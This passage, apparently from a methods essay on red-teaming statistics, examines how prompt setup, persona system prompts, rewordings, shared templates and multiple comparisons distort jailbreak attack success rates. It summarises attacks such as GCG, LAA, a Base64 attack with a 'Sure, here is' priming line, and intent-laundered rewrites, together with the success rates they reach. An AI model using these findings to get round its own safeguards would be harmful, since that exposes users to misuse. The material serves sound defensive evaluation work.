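- the target's system prompt and chat format (the markers that show the model where the developer's instructions, the user's message and its own reply begin);
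- numerical settings, such as the temperature, the maximum response length and the precision of the model's weights.

Some of these changes are best averaged over. If users might phrase a request either way, the team has no reason to prefer the rate for one phrasing. But other changes define a different system, so if a product always runs with one system prompt, a test under another prompt doesn't measure that product's attack success rate.

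### One attack, six setups

Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack, which searches for a string to add to the request, against Llama 3.1 8B in six setups. They used the first 100 HarmBench goals and 250 search steps each time, and counted a goal as a success if any prompt from the search worked. They think a careful researcher might choose any of the six setups.

| Chat format | Token filter | Precision | Success rate |
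|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta | nanoGCG | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta | Allows non-ASCII characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

Removing the system message cut the attack success rate by 30 points compared with the same setup in Meta's format, far more than chance would explain. A tester might not expect this change to make the model harder to break.

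The 14-point spread among the other five setups is harder to interpret. If all five had a true rate of 77%, independent tests with 100 goals each would typically span about ten points. These five shared their goals, so chance should produce a smaller spread, and some of the difference is probably real. But we can't tell from the table which change caused it. The 8-bit setup's rate is six points lower than that of the setup that differs only in precision, a gap that could easily be chance. The paper says that 8-bit precision lowers the rate by 14 points, but that figure comes from a comparison with the Hugging Face setup, which also has a different chat format.

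Few of these differences are just noise. If the product runs at 8-bit precision, the test should use the 8-bit model, along with the product's system message and chat format. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and GCG can find token sequences that no typed message would produce. The strict token filter removes these sequences, so it gives the correct rate for an attacker who types into a chat window. Beyer and colleagues found that the filters in two widely used tools, nanoGCG and HarmBench, often let such sequences through.

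A bug in the attack code can matter as much as any deliberate choice. Llama 2 starts each response with an invisible whitespace token. GCG succeeded on 91% of 100 goals against the 7-billion-parameter chat model when Beyer and colleagues accounted for this token, and on 63% when they did not. Anyone who used the faulty code would conclude that the model was safer, or GCG weaker, than it was.

A model's responses can vary even at temperature 0, as an earlier section showed. Chouldechova and colleagues also saw responses vary under a setting that should always pick the most likely next token, and they suspect the cause was splitting the model across several graphics processors at reduced precision. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse or comply flipped 7.8% of the time on average at temperature 0, and 19.4% at temperature 1.

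The limit on response length also affects the success rate. HarmBench found that success rates fell as the limit rose. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that the extra text made harmful answers harmless, and suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the complete response, since that is what a user would see.

### How a persona changes the rate

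A system prompt can change the attack success rate without mentioning safety. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give seven open models a personality. They compared six "operational states", their term for the condition that earlier context puts a model in: one with no personality, and one for each of the Big Five traits from psychology.

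Park and colleagues tested PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA on 50 goals from AdvBench. AutoDAN evolves human-written jailbreaks, and LAA refines a prompt using the model's next-token probabilities. They prepared each attack against the model with no personality, then sent the same prompts in all six states at temperature 0. The table gives the results for LAA. The last column is the standard deviation across the six states, derived from a stability index in the paper.

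| Model | No personality | Lowest with a personality | Highest with a personality | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 10% | 58% | 20 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 6% | 38% | 10 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 72% | 84% | 6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38% | 86% | 19 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 90% | 96% | 2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 92% | 100% | 3 points |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 1 point |

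The last three models look stable partly because their rates are near 100% and have little room to rise. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 look equally vulnerable without a personality prompt, but with the extraversion prompt their rates are 80% and 38%, respectively.

No trait was consistently safe or dangerous. The conscientiousness prompt raised the rate on Llama 2 7B by 56 points under LAA, by four under PAIR and not at all under AutoDAN. When Park and colleagues sent the harmful requests without an attack, every model refused all of them in every state, so the personalities affected refusals only when combined with a jailbreak.

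Ordinary role prompts had similar effects. Park and colleagues tested 15 from a public collection on Llama 2 13B with LAA. The attack success rate was 14% without a role. Asking the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised it to 64%, and asking it to act as a performance engineer lowered it to 4%.

They also had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each personality prompt. They emphasize that the five traits stayed in the same order, but for every trait the paraphrases averaged 6 to 17 percentage points higher than the original wording. The original agreeableness prompt gave a rate of 6%, which suggests that an agreeable model is safer than one with no personality, but its paraphrases averaged 18%, which suggests the opposite.

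Park and colleagues have some evidence that the personalities changed more than how the answers looked to the judge. They trained a simple classifier to predict success from the model's internal activity just before it started to reply. The classifier's average output for each state had a correlation of 0.94 with that state's success rate. That is based on only six data points, though, and the correlation fell to 0.61 when they applied the classifier to the 15 role prompts.

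A team with one product should test with that product's system prompt, and test again when the prompt changes. A company that sells access to a model has customers who write thousands of system prompts, so it should test with a sample of system prompts, much as it does with goals.

### Saying the same thing another way

Researchers found this problem earlier in ordinary benchmarks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points. More recently, researchers have examined whether responses to harmful requests are as sensitive to harmless changes in wording.

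Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 goals from HarmBench and AdvBench and prepared four other versions of each: a paraphrase made by translating the goal out of English and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese phrases mixed in, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent the same text to five models at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses, and its verdicts agreed well with a person's on a sample of 185.

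The mean rate of unsafe answers across the five models changed little, staying between 8% and 13% for every version. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and five of those were decreases. The one significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini, whose rate rose from 7.6% to 13.5% when the goals were translated into Chinese.

Results for individual goals were much less stable. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of all goals got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of goals in the original wording and to fewer in each of the other four. But different goals failed in different wordings, so 27.8% got an unsafe answer in at least one of the five.

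To check whether randomness in the responses explained this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The text often changed, but no goal went from safe to unsafe, which is good evidence against randomness as the explanation for those two models. They did not repeat the check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest effect, and *The Instability of Safety* shows that a model's decision can flip even at temperature 0.

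The check may also miss errors by the judge. If the same prompt keeps producing nearly the same response, the judge will probably give the same verdict each time, right or wrong. A new wording can produce a different response, which creates another chance for error. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, four extra wordings would cause about 4% of goals to be falsely counted as exposed. Some of the 5% to 13% could therefore be judge error, though probably not all of it.

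Models show the same inconsistency on harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues tested 250 of them and found that 6% to 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in another. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) also found models accepting one wording of a harmless request and refusing a close paraphrase.

### Goals that test something else

Rewording only makes sense if the original goal was a good test. As the first section described, Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found many that a model could answer without breaking any policy. They explain how this happens in their notes on the ten Political Activities prompts.

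Eight of the ten prompts begin with "Can you" or "Could you", and they generally don't name a specific candidate, policy or audience. One asks whether the model can generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied that it could help and asked for more information, but produced no campaign materials. Another asks for automated campaign emails, and two of Llama 3's three examples were for a company rather than a politician. Llama 3 refused the only prompt that would clearly violate the policy if answered, which asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

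Beyer and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in AdvBench, which includes questions about drugs that are illegal in only some places.

Goal lists can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that AdvBench and HarmBench rely on blatant language, such as "steal confidential information" or "without getting caught", that is likely to trigger a refusal. When they rewrote the AdvBench goals without such language, the average success rate across ten models rose from about 4% to 88%. The rewriting also changed the setting of some requests, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

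They also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 goals were nearly identical to another goal. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of grade-school math problems. The correction for near-duplicate goals therefore probably matters for AdvBench, although a model may not treat two goals alike just because their text is similar.

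For the team with 25 categories, a category ranks higher if its questions are mild and lower if they are blatant. Before the scan, someone should read each question and check whether a complete answer would violate the team's policy, which would catch the mild ones. To find out whether a category with blatant questions is more vulnerable than its rank suggests, the team has to try other wordings.

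### One template per category

Suppose the team wraps all its phishing goals in a role-play story and all its malware goals in a fake system-error message. The phishing attacks succeed 34% of the time and the malware attacks 20%. The 14-point gap could come from the topics or from the wrappers, and testing more goals won't show which, because every new goal would get its category's wrapper.

The same thing happens when categories are types of attack. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) sent 520 AdvBench goals to seven open models, including or omitting different parts of the prompt. One part was a line telling the model to begin with "Sure, here is a ..." if it knew the answer. A Base64 attack on one version of the Zephyr model succeeded on 96% of goals with that line and on none without it. A scanner that groups all Base64 attacks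 into one category could therefore report either rate, depending on whether its prompts include the line.

The line also doesn't always help the attacker. With a different attack, which adds a string of odd tokens to the request, the line raised the success rate from 54% to 95% on that version of Zephyr but lowered it from 33% to 19% on another. Machado and colleagues also reviewed 40 papers on jailbreaks and found that only about 5% used statistical tests to check whether changes to the prompt affected the rate.

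The section on sampling error split the variance into the draw of goals and the draw of responses. A template shared by many goals adds a third term. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation of the true success rate from one template to another. If the team divides $n$ goals evenly among $T$ randomly chosen templates and makes $m$ attempts on each goal, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var} = \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}}_{\text{draw of templates}} + \underbrace{\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n}}_{\text{draw of goals}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nm}}_{\text{draw of responses}}.$$

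The first term shrinks only when more templates are added. Messing's longer formula has separate terms for judges, temperatures and interactions, and its template term also shrinks only with more templates.

A category might have a true average attack success rate of 20%, with a standard deviation of ten points across templates. With 100 goals and one attempt per goal, the random sampling of goals and responses contributes a combined standard error of four points.

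| Design | From templates | From goals and responses | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 100 goals | 10.0 points | 4.0 points | 10.8 points |
| 1 template, 10,000 goals | 10.0 points | 0.4 points | 10.0 points |
| 5 templates, 100 goals | 4.5 points | 4.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 20 templates, 100 goals | 2.2 points | 4.0 points | 4.6 points |

Using 100 times as many goals barely reduces the error. Dividing the original 100 goals among five templates nearly halves it and needs no extra attempts. When two categories use separate templates, the gap between their success rates must be about 30 points to be statistically significant with one template each, and about 17 points with five. A gap of 11 points would be significant under the ordinary formula, which ignores templates.

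With only one template, the team can't estimate this error from its own data. With five, it can estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the five templates' rates by $\sqrt{5}$. If each template has its own 20 goals, this includes the error from goals and responses. Five rates give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the 95% interval should extend 2.78 standard errors on either side (about 17 points in this example) instead of 1.96.

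If the categories are topics, the team can compare them more accurately by using the same five templates in all of them. A template that raises the success rate by ten points in every category then cancels out of the comparisons, just as shared goal difficulty does in a paired test. The remaining error comes from templates that work better on some topics than on others.

### How large is the template error?

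Ten points is realistic for some systems and much too high for others. It matches the spread across personalities for Llama 2 13B under LAA, but the spreads for the other models in that experiment ranged from one to 20 points. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the standard deviation across the five wordings was between one and six points. All of these somewhat overestimate $\sigma_T$, because they include variation that arises when a particular set of goals happens to suit one template.

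A template shared by all goals can move the average rate more than separate rewordings of each goal, because a system prompt or wrapper affects every goal at once. When each goal has its own rewording, some rewordings will help the attacker and others will hurt, so much of the effect averages out over many goals. This may be why Zhou and colleagues saw many goals flip while the average rates stayed almost the same. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures models' sensitivity to prompt changes, analyzes rewordings as variation within each question.

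Messing provides the best evidence that wording sometimes hardly matters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. (Messing also found that wording had a negligible average effect in a safety benchmark, but that test varied the judge's wording.) Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from jailbreaks, but the result is a good reason to measure the template error before putting much effort into reducing it. If $\sigma_T$ is three points, one template and 100 goals give a standard error of 5.0 points, and extra templates can lower it only to 4.0.

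*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) concludes that instructions to red-teamers matter nearly as much as the choice of target model. The paper compares how much a statistical model's predictions vary depending on which factors it includes. The variance was 0.293 with the target model, 0.243 with the instruction template and harm domain, and 0.228 with none of these. But the template and domain added only 0.015 to that baseline, while the target model added 0.065.

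Messing recommends a small pilot that varies each factor. A team could run 20 goals from a few categories, each under five templates. If the success rates hardly differ between templates, the team can use the rest of its budget to test more goals.

### The attacker chooses the template

Attackers don't choose templates at random, which weakens the case for averaging over templates as if they were, like goals, a random sample of what the system will face. If one template works on 90% of goals and 19 others never work, the average success rate is 4.5%, but anyone who finds the working template online will succeed on 90% of goals. On this view, a security test should report the success rate of the best template, because templates that nobody would use lower the average.

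That is a strong argument, but reporting the maximum changes what the test estimates. As the team adds randomly chosen templates, the average stabilizes while the maximum keeps rising. If the templates' true rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of ten points, the best of five will be about 32% on average, the best of 20 about 39% and the best of 100 about 45%. The maximum therefore depends on how many templates the team tried, and it is only a lower bound on what a more persistent attacker could find. The highest measured rate also tends to overstate that template's true rate by chance, so the team should measure the template again on new goals.

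The maximum can also mean either the highest rate for any single template or the share of goals on which at least one template works. Researchers have called both "Top-1". Zhou and colleagues' data show how much the choice matters. The figures in the first two columns come from the rates they published, and the 25% for DeepSeek-V3 is approximate.

| Model | Average of five wordings | Worst single wording | Any of five wordings |
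|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 20% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 15% | 28% |

DeepSeek-V3 looks less safe than Gemini 2.5 Pro on average and under its worst wording, but Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly higher attack success rate when the attacker can try all five wordings. Testing only the original wording would have given 19% for DeepSeek-V3 and 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

As with repeated attempts, the average suits ordinary users and the any-of-five rate suits a determined attacker, who makes five attempts per goal. The team can calculate both rates from one scan if it runs every goal in all 25 categories under the same number of templates. A category tested with 20 templates has more chances to produce a high maximum than an equally vulnerable category tested with two.

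## Comparing many rates at once and picking the worst

The more categories a team tests, the higher the top measured rate will tend to be by chance alone. Suppose all 25 categories have a true rate of 20%. With 100 goals in each, the standard error is four percentage points. On average, the highest measured rate will be about 28% and the lowest about 12%.

The team ranks the 28% category first and spends a month on a fix that does nothing. It then retests the category with 100 new goals. The true rate is still 20%, so the new result will be about 20% on average, and the fix will appear to have lowered the rate by eight points. The rate in the category that scored 12% will appear to have risen by eight points while the team neglected it.

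Statisticians use the term "regression to the mean" for this drift back toward the average. A category ranks first partly because it is vulnerable and partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to a new test. The overstatement in the first result is a selection bias called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Each of the 25 rates is unbiased on its own, but picking a category because its rate was high introduces the bias.

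The other categories in the top five have the same problem to a smaller degree. The top five measured rates will average about 25%, so five useless fixes would appear to lower them by about five points on average.

Retesting on the same 100 goals would hide part of the effect, because the responses would be new but any luck in which goals the team wrote would remain. With the spread of success probabilities in the earlier worked case, about a third of the variance comes from the goals. The top category would then fall from 28% to about 23%, and the team would attribute the five-point drop to its fix.

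When 25 categories are equally vulnerable, the highest measured attack success rate overstates the true rate by about two standard errors on average. Microsoft's default scan uses four categories with ten prompts each. If every true rate were 20%, the highest of the four measured rates would average about 33%.

Selection inflates the top rate most when all the categories are equally vulnerable. If one category's true rate were 60% and the rest were at 20%, that category would come first because it is more vulnerable, and selection would add almost nothing to its rate. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that the winner's curse inflated the top scores on 14 language model benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The largest inflation was on a benchmark with 81 models and only 50 tasks. When the leading models are about equally good, halving the inflation takes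 about four times as many tasks.

### Three hundred comparisons

Twenty-five categories make 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. If all the true rates are equal and the team tests every pair at the 5% level, it should expect about 15 significant differences, all of them false. These will tend to cluster, because a category that scored high by luck will differ from many others at once, and a cluster can easily look like a real pattern.

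This risk has two common measures. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a family, the set of tests that the team corrects together. The false discovery rate is the average share of findings that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no findings. If a method holds the false discovery rate to 10% and regularly produces lists of ten findings, about one finding per list will be false.

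Correcting for 300 pairs weakens a conclusion from the section on sampling error. The team's fifth-ranked category, at 34%, was clearly higher than any category at 21% or below when compared with the others one at a time. But the scan determined which category ranked fifth, so any of the 300 pairs could have ended up in that comparison. Keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% across all 300 pairs lowers the cutoff to about 12%.

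The team can avoid most of these comparisons by testing whether each category's rate exceeds a tolerable limit, say 10%. That takes 25 tests instead of 300. The tests still need a correction, because if every category were exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about $1-0.95^{25} = 72\%$.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Here are made-up p-values for five categories that the team tests against the 10% limit. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as high as the measured one if the true rate were 10%. The other columns give each method's cutoff at the 5% level.

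| Category | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Malware | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Fraud | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Harassment | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Self-harm | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, the team would flag the first four.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, 0.01, as the cutoff for each test. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, however the tests are related. Only phishing passes at this cutoff.

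To apply Holm's method, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4, the third with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. That is fraud's, at 0.028 against a threshold of 0.0167, so the team flags only phishing and malware. Holm has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer categories, so Bonferroni's only real advantage is simplicity.

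Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate instead. The team compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with a cutoff of $i \times 0.05/5$, finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its cutoff, and flags that category and every category with a smaller p-value. Harassment fails because its p-value of 0.045 is above its cutoff of 0.040, but fraud passes, so the team flags phishing, malware and fraud. Malware would still be flagged if its p-value were 0.021, just above its cutoff of 0.020, because fraud has a larger p-value and passes.

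The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or, roughly, tend to err in the same direction. Tests that compare categories with separate goals against a fixed limit should meet that condition. Tests of the 300 pairs may not, because a chance error in one category's rate makes some differences too large and others too small.

Benjamini-Hochberg is usually the better choice for a shortlist of fixes, because a false entry wastes only the work on that fix. Controlling the family-wise error rate makes more sense when a single mistake would undermine the whole claim, such as that one model is safer than each of nine rivals. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) used Bonferroni to compare attack success rates between harm categories. Any of these methods may flag nothing, whereas a rule of fixing the top five selects five categories even when all 25 are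 equally vulnerable.

The team has to choose the family of comparisons before it sees the results. In the example where every true rate is 20%, the highest and lowest categories will typically be about 16 points apart, which gives a p-value of about 0.005 for that pair. If the team picks five interesting pairs after seeing the results and corrects for five tests, the adjusted p-value is about 0.03 and the difference looks real. If it corrects for all 300 pairs, the adjusted p-value is 1.

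Drug regulators deal with the same problem. *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), guidance from the Australian medicines regulator (TGA), describes splitting the permitted error among hypotheses in proportions that researchers specify beforehand. The team could likewise name a few categories in advance as its main concern and treat the rest as exploratory.

### What the corrections cost

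A stricter cutoff needs more data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how much more for 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks. Bonferroni raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors. To keep 80% power, the required sample grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{3.23+0.84}{1.96+0.84}\right)^2 \approx 2.11.$$

Holm needs at most the same increase as Bonferroni. Before correction, 11 of the 40 comparisons used benchmarks too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, including all seven comparisons with gaps of two points or less. Bonferroni raised the total to 14. Benjamini-Hochberg was milder, and no difference above five points lost its significance.

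The required sample size grows slowly with the number of comparisons. By the same formula, 300 comparisons need about 2.7 times the original sample, so the team would need about 530 goals per category, instead of about 200, to distinguish a true rate of 20% from one of 10%.

Arawjo simulated evaluations with three to 20 conditions, such as models or prompts, all tested on the same items. The results below are for pass-or-fail data, averaged over all the simulated sample sizes. Power is how often the test showed that the best condition differed from every other.

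| Method | Family-wise error | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by using the logical relations between comparisons. For example, if A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both. Romano-Wolf resamples the items to estimate how large the biggest difference tends to be by chance, which helps when the conditions share items and their results are correlated. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer for fewer items or whenever a condition has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. Attack success rates near zero will often fall under that exception. The team could use either method to compare several defenses on the same goals. When it compares categories, Romano-Wolf has little correlation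 to use because each category has different goals.

All the methods had low power, so the choice among them matters less than the amount of data. Benjamini-Hochberg's family-wise error was low probably because no conditions differed in the simulations. When some differences are real, it produces more false positives. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested how well audits detect planted effects. In that test, Holm flagged almost the same cases as Bonferroni, while Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects but with much lower precision.

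### Searching for weaknesses nobody has listed

The team started with a fixed list of categories. Some red-teaming systems instead have a language model explore the target and report patterns in its behavior, so the number of hypotheses isn't known beforehand. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated false discovery rates from about 40% to 95%.

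They reduced this with e-values, which work like winnings from bets. A tester starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the behavior is absent. If that hypothesis is true, the expected total after any number of bets is at most one dollar, so a large total is evidence that the behavior is present. The tester can multiply the results of successive rounds, which isn't valid with p-values.

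A method called eBH selects findings by sorting the e-values from largest to smallest. For $K$ hypotheses and a false discovery limit of $\alpha$, it keeps the top $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(k\alpha)$. With 25 hypotheses and a 10% limit, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 250, but five findings need only 50 each. Unlike Benjamini-Hochberg, eBH guarantees the false discovery limit however the tests are related.

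Madras and colleagues first let each system explore with half its queries and used the other half to test what it reported. With eBH, the false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the systems found 36% fewer real behaviors on average.

The paper's method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss. In each round, a language model chooses a new behavior or one already under test, and new queries update that behavior's e-value. The experiments stopped testing a behavior when its e-value reached 50 or after three rounds. In the basic version, the model choosing behaviors receives only the broad range of each e-value and never the target's responses. This restriction allows the final eBH step to use the number of behaviors tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance, so each finding needs less evidence. DISCO found more real behaviors than the comparable methods that also held the false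 discovery rate to 10%.

None of the five tasks involved jailbreaks. Madras and colleagues also caution that a behavior found with their system's prompts may not generalize to prompts generated in other ways. A team using DISCO to find vulnerabilities would still need to check them with prompts from another source.

### Testing the selected categories again

The simplest remedy for the winner's curse is to use the first scan only to choose categories, then measure the chosen ones on new goals. The new rates have no selection bias because they weren't used to choose the categories. To measure a fix, the team should run both the old and the new version of the model on the new goals. With 100 new goals in each of five categories, that takes 1,000 attempts, compared with 2,500 for the original scan.

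New goals are even more important when a team improves a defense by trial and error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out items when the same 16 items were reused throughout, and one to five points higher with 256 items. A team does much the same thing when it keeps rewriting a system prompt until the attack success rate falls on the same 100 goals.

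McNemar's test doesn't solve this, because its error rate holds for one fixed candidate on new items. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates or reusing the items voids that guarantee. They recommend scoring the starting and final versions on items the loop never used. With 64 such items, the reported improvement was right on average, but single estimates were off by about six points.

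### Shrinking noisy rates toward the average

If the team can't afford a retest, it can reduce the expected bias by moving each rate toward the average of all the categories. Let $\bar{r}$ be that average, $\hat{r}_i$ the measured rate of category $i$, $\text{SE}_i$ its standard error and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the true rates between categories. The shrunken rate is

$$\tilde{r}_i = \bar{r} + w_i(\hat{r}_i-\bar{r}), \qquad w_i = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\text{SE}_i^2}.$$

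Suppose the 25 measured rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of five points and a maximum of 30%. Their variance is 25, of which the four-point standard error accounts for 16, leaving 9 for real differences, so $w = 9/25 = 0.36$. The top category's shrunken rate is 20 + 0.36 × 10 = 23.6%. If the measured rates had a standard deviation of four points, sampling error would account for all of their variance, and every category's rate would shrink to 20%.

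When every category has the same number of goals, shrinkage changes the rates but not their order, so it can't improve the choice of the top five. It can change the order when categories have different numbers of goals. A rate of 35% on only 20 goals has a standard error of about nine points and shrinks to 21.5%, which ranks that category below the one that scored 30% on 100 goals.

In one analysis by Hu and Tang, winning instructions chosen on 16 items scored an average of five points higher on those items than on held-out items. A similar correction brought the average within 0.6 points of the held-out score, but it was much less reliable for a single run. The team would have the same difficulty, because a variance estimated from 25 rates is rough. The 9 in the example could plausibly be 2 or 16, which would put $w$ between about 0.1 and 0.5.

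Shrinkage also assumes that the categories are broadly alike. If 24 categories have true success rates near 10% and one has a true rate of 80%, shrinkage pulls that one toward the rest and makes a serious weakness look milder. The team should leave such a category out of the average and report it separately.

### Intervals that account for the selection

An ordinary confidence interval can also mislead when the team computes it only for the category with the highest rate. Suppose 25 categories all have a true rate of 20%, and the top one has 28 successes in 100 attempts. Its Wilson interval is 20.1% to 37.5%, which just excludes the true rate. With 100 attempts per category, the top category's interval would lie entirely above 20% more than half the time.

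One solution is to widen all 25 intervals so that there is a 95% chance that every one contains its true rate. The interval for whichever category ranks first is then valid too. For small evaluations, Arawjo recommends doing this with the Šidák correction, which is nearly the same as Bonferroni. With this correction, the top category's interval runs from 16.5% to 43.3%.

Xu and colleagues estimate the bias and subtract it. They repeatedly draw a random set of tasks, somewhat smaller than the full benchmark, and rank the models on each set. The correction is the average amount by which the winner's score on a set exceeds its score on the full benchmark, scaled to the full sample size. When they ranked models on half of each benchmark and rescored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It can overcorrect when the real differences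 are about as large as the noise, which is common near the team's cutoff.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a method for evaluating a shortlist of prompts after the search that produced it has finished. SIREN repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items into two parts. One part sets each prompt's weight, and the other measures performance. The confidence interval covers the uncertainty from both steps.

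SIREN estimates a weighted average over the shortlisted prompts, which may not be what a team choosing one defense wants to know. Its guarantee requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, so it doesn't directly cover picking the single best prompt. With the setting in the main experiments, two prompts that score 80% and 60% would get weights of 55% and 45%, so the result is close to a plain average. Testing the chosen defense on new goals answers the team's question more directly.

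### Comparisons that never reach the report

A report may contain only one comparison even though the team tried many. Suppose the team has three judges, five templates and four attempt budgets. It can then compare the same two defenses in 60 ways, and could keep trying them until one defense looks clearly better. The 60 results are far from independent because they share most of their data. But if they amount to even five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 23%.

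*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choices that multiply in this way, including the prompt, model, decoding settings, retries and metric, and notes that many of them are easy to change and have no principled default. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) distinguishes the risk that a randomly chosen reasonable configuration gives a false conclusion from the possibility that someone could deliberately find one that does. Even a careful team that tries only one configuration faces the first risk.

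Choosing a judge can introduce the same bias. If the team tries ten judge prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with human labels, the agreement it reports will probably be too high. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this happens even when the model isn't trained on the labels. The team needs a second set of labels to estimate the chosen judge's error rates.

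Adding goals until a difference becomes significant is another form of repeated testing. Some tests remain valid no matter how often the team checks the results, but they required about 2.15 times as many questions on the largest benchmark in Kotawala's study.

The usual protection is to write down the judge, templates, budget and family of tests before the scan. But a team could easily have tried the analysis before writing it down, because the language model is always available. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis before the next model comes out. A team that scans every release can do this with little extra work by fixing its analysis now and applying it to the next version.

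### When missing a weakness is worse than a false alarm

The corrections make a test more likely to miss a real weakness. With 100 goals and a 10% limit, an uncorrected test misses a category with a true rate of 20% about 13% of the time, while a test with a Bonferroni correction for 25 categories misses it 46% of the time. Some people will object that this caution is misplaced in security, because a false alarm wastes some engineering time but a missed weakness could let attackers do real harm.

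For the first scan, I think this objection is right.

The team can use a loose cutoff there and retest whatever it flags on new goals, since a category that it doesn't flag gets no second test. If all 25 categories were at the 10% limit, an uncorrected 5% test would wrongly flag only about one, so checking the false alarms would take little work.

The objection is weaker when the team can fix only five categories, because each false alarm on the final list takes the place of a category that may have a real weakness. It doesn't apply to claims that a defense works, because a false positive there leads the team to deploy a useless fix and stop working on the weakness. The team should use the stricter test for those claims.

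## Do the rankings hold still?

The errors described so far change individual success rates, but the team with 25 attack categories will act on the ranking. How often the ranking changes depends on both the errors and the gaps between the rates.

### Measuring how much a ranking moves

Suppose the team scans the same model twice and writes new goals for the second scan. Kendall's tau compares the two rankings one pair of categories at a time. A pair is concordant if both scans put the same category higher, and discordant if the order flips, which is a ranking reversal. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ categories,

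$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

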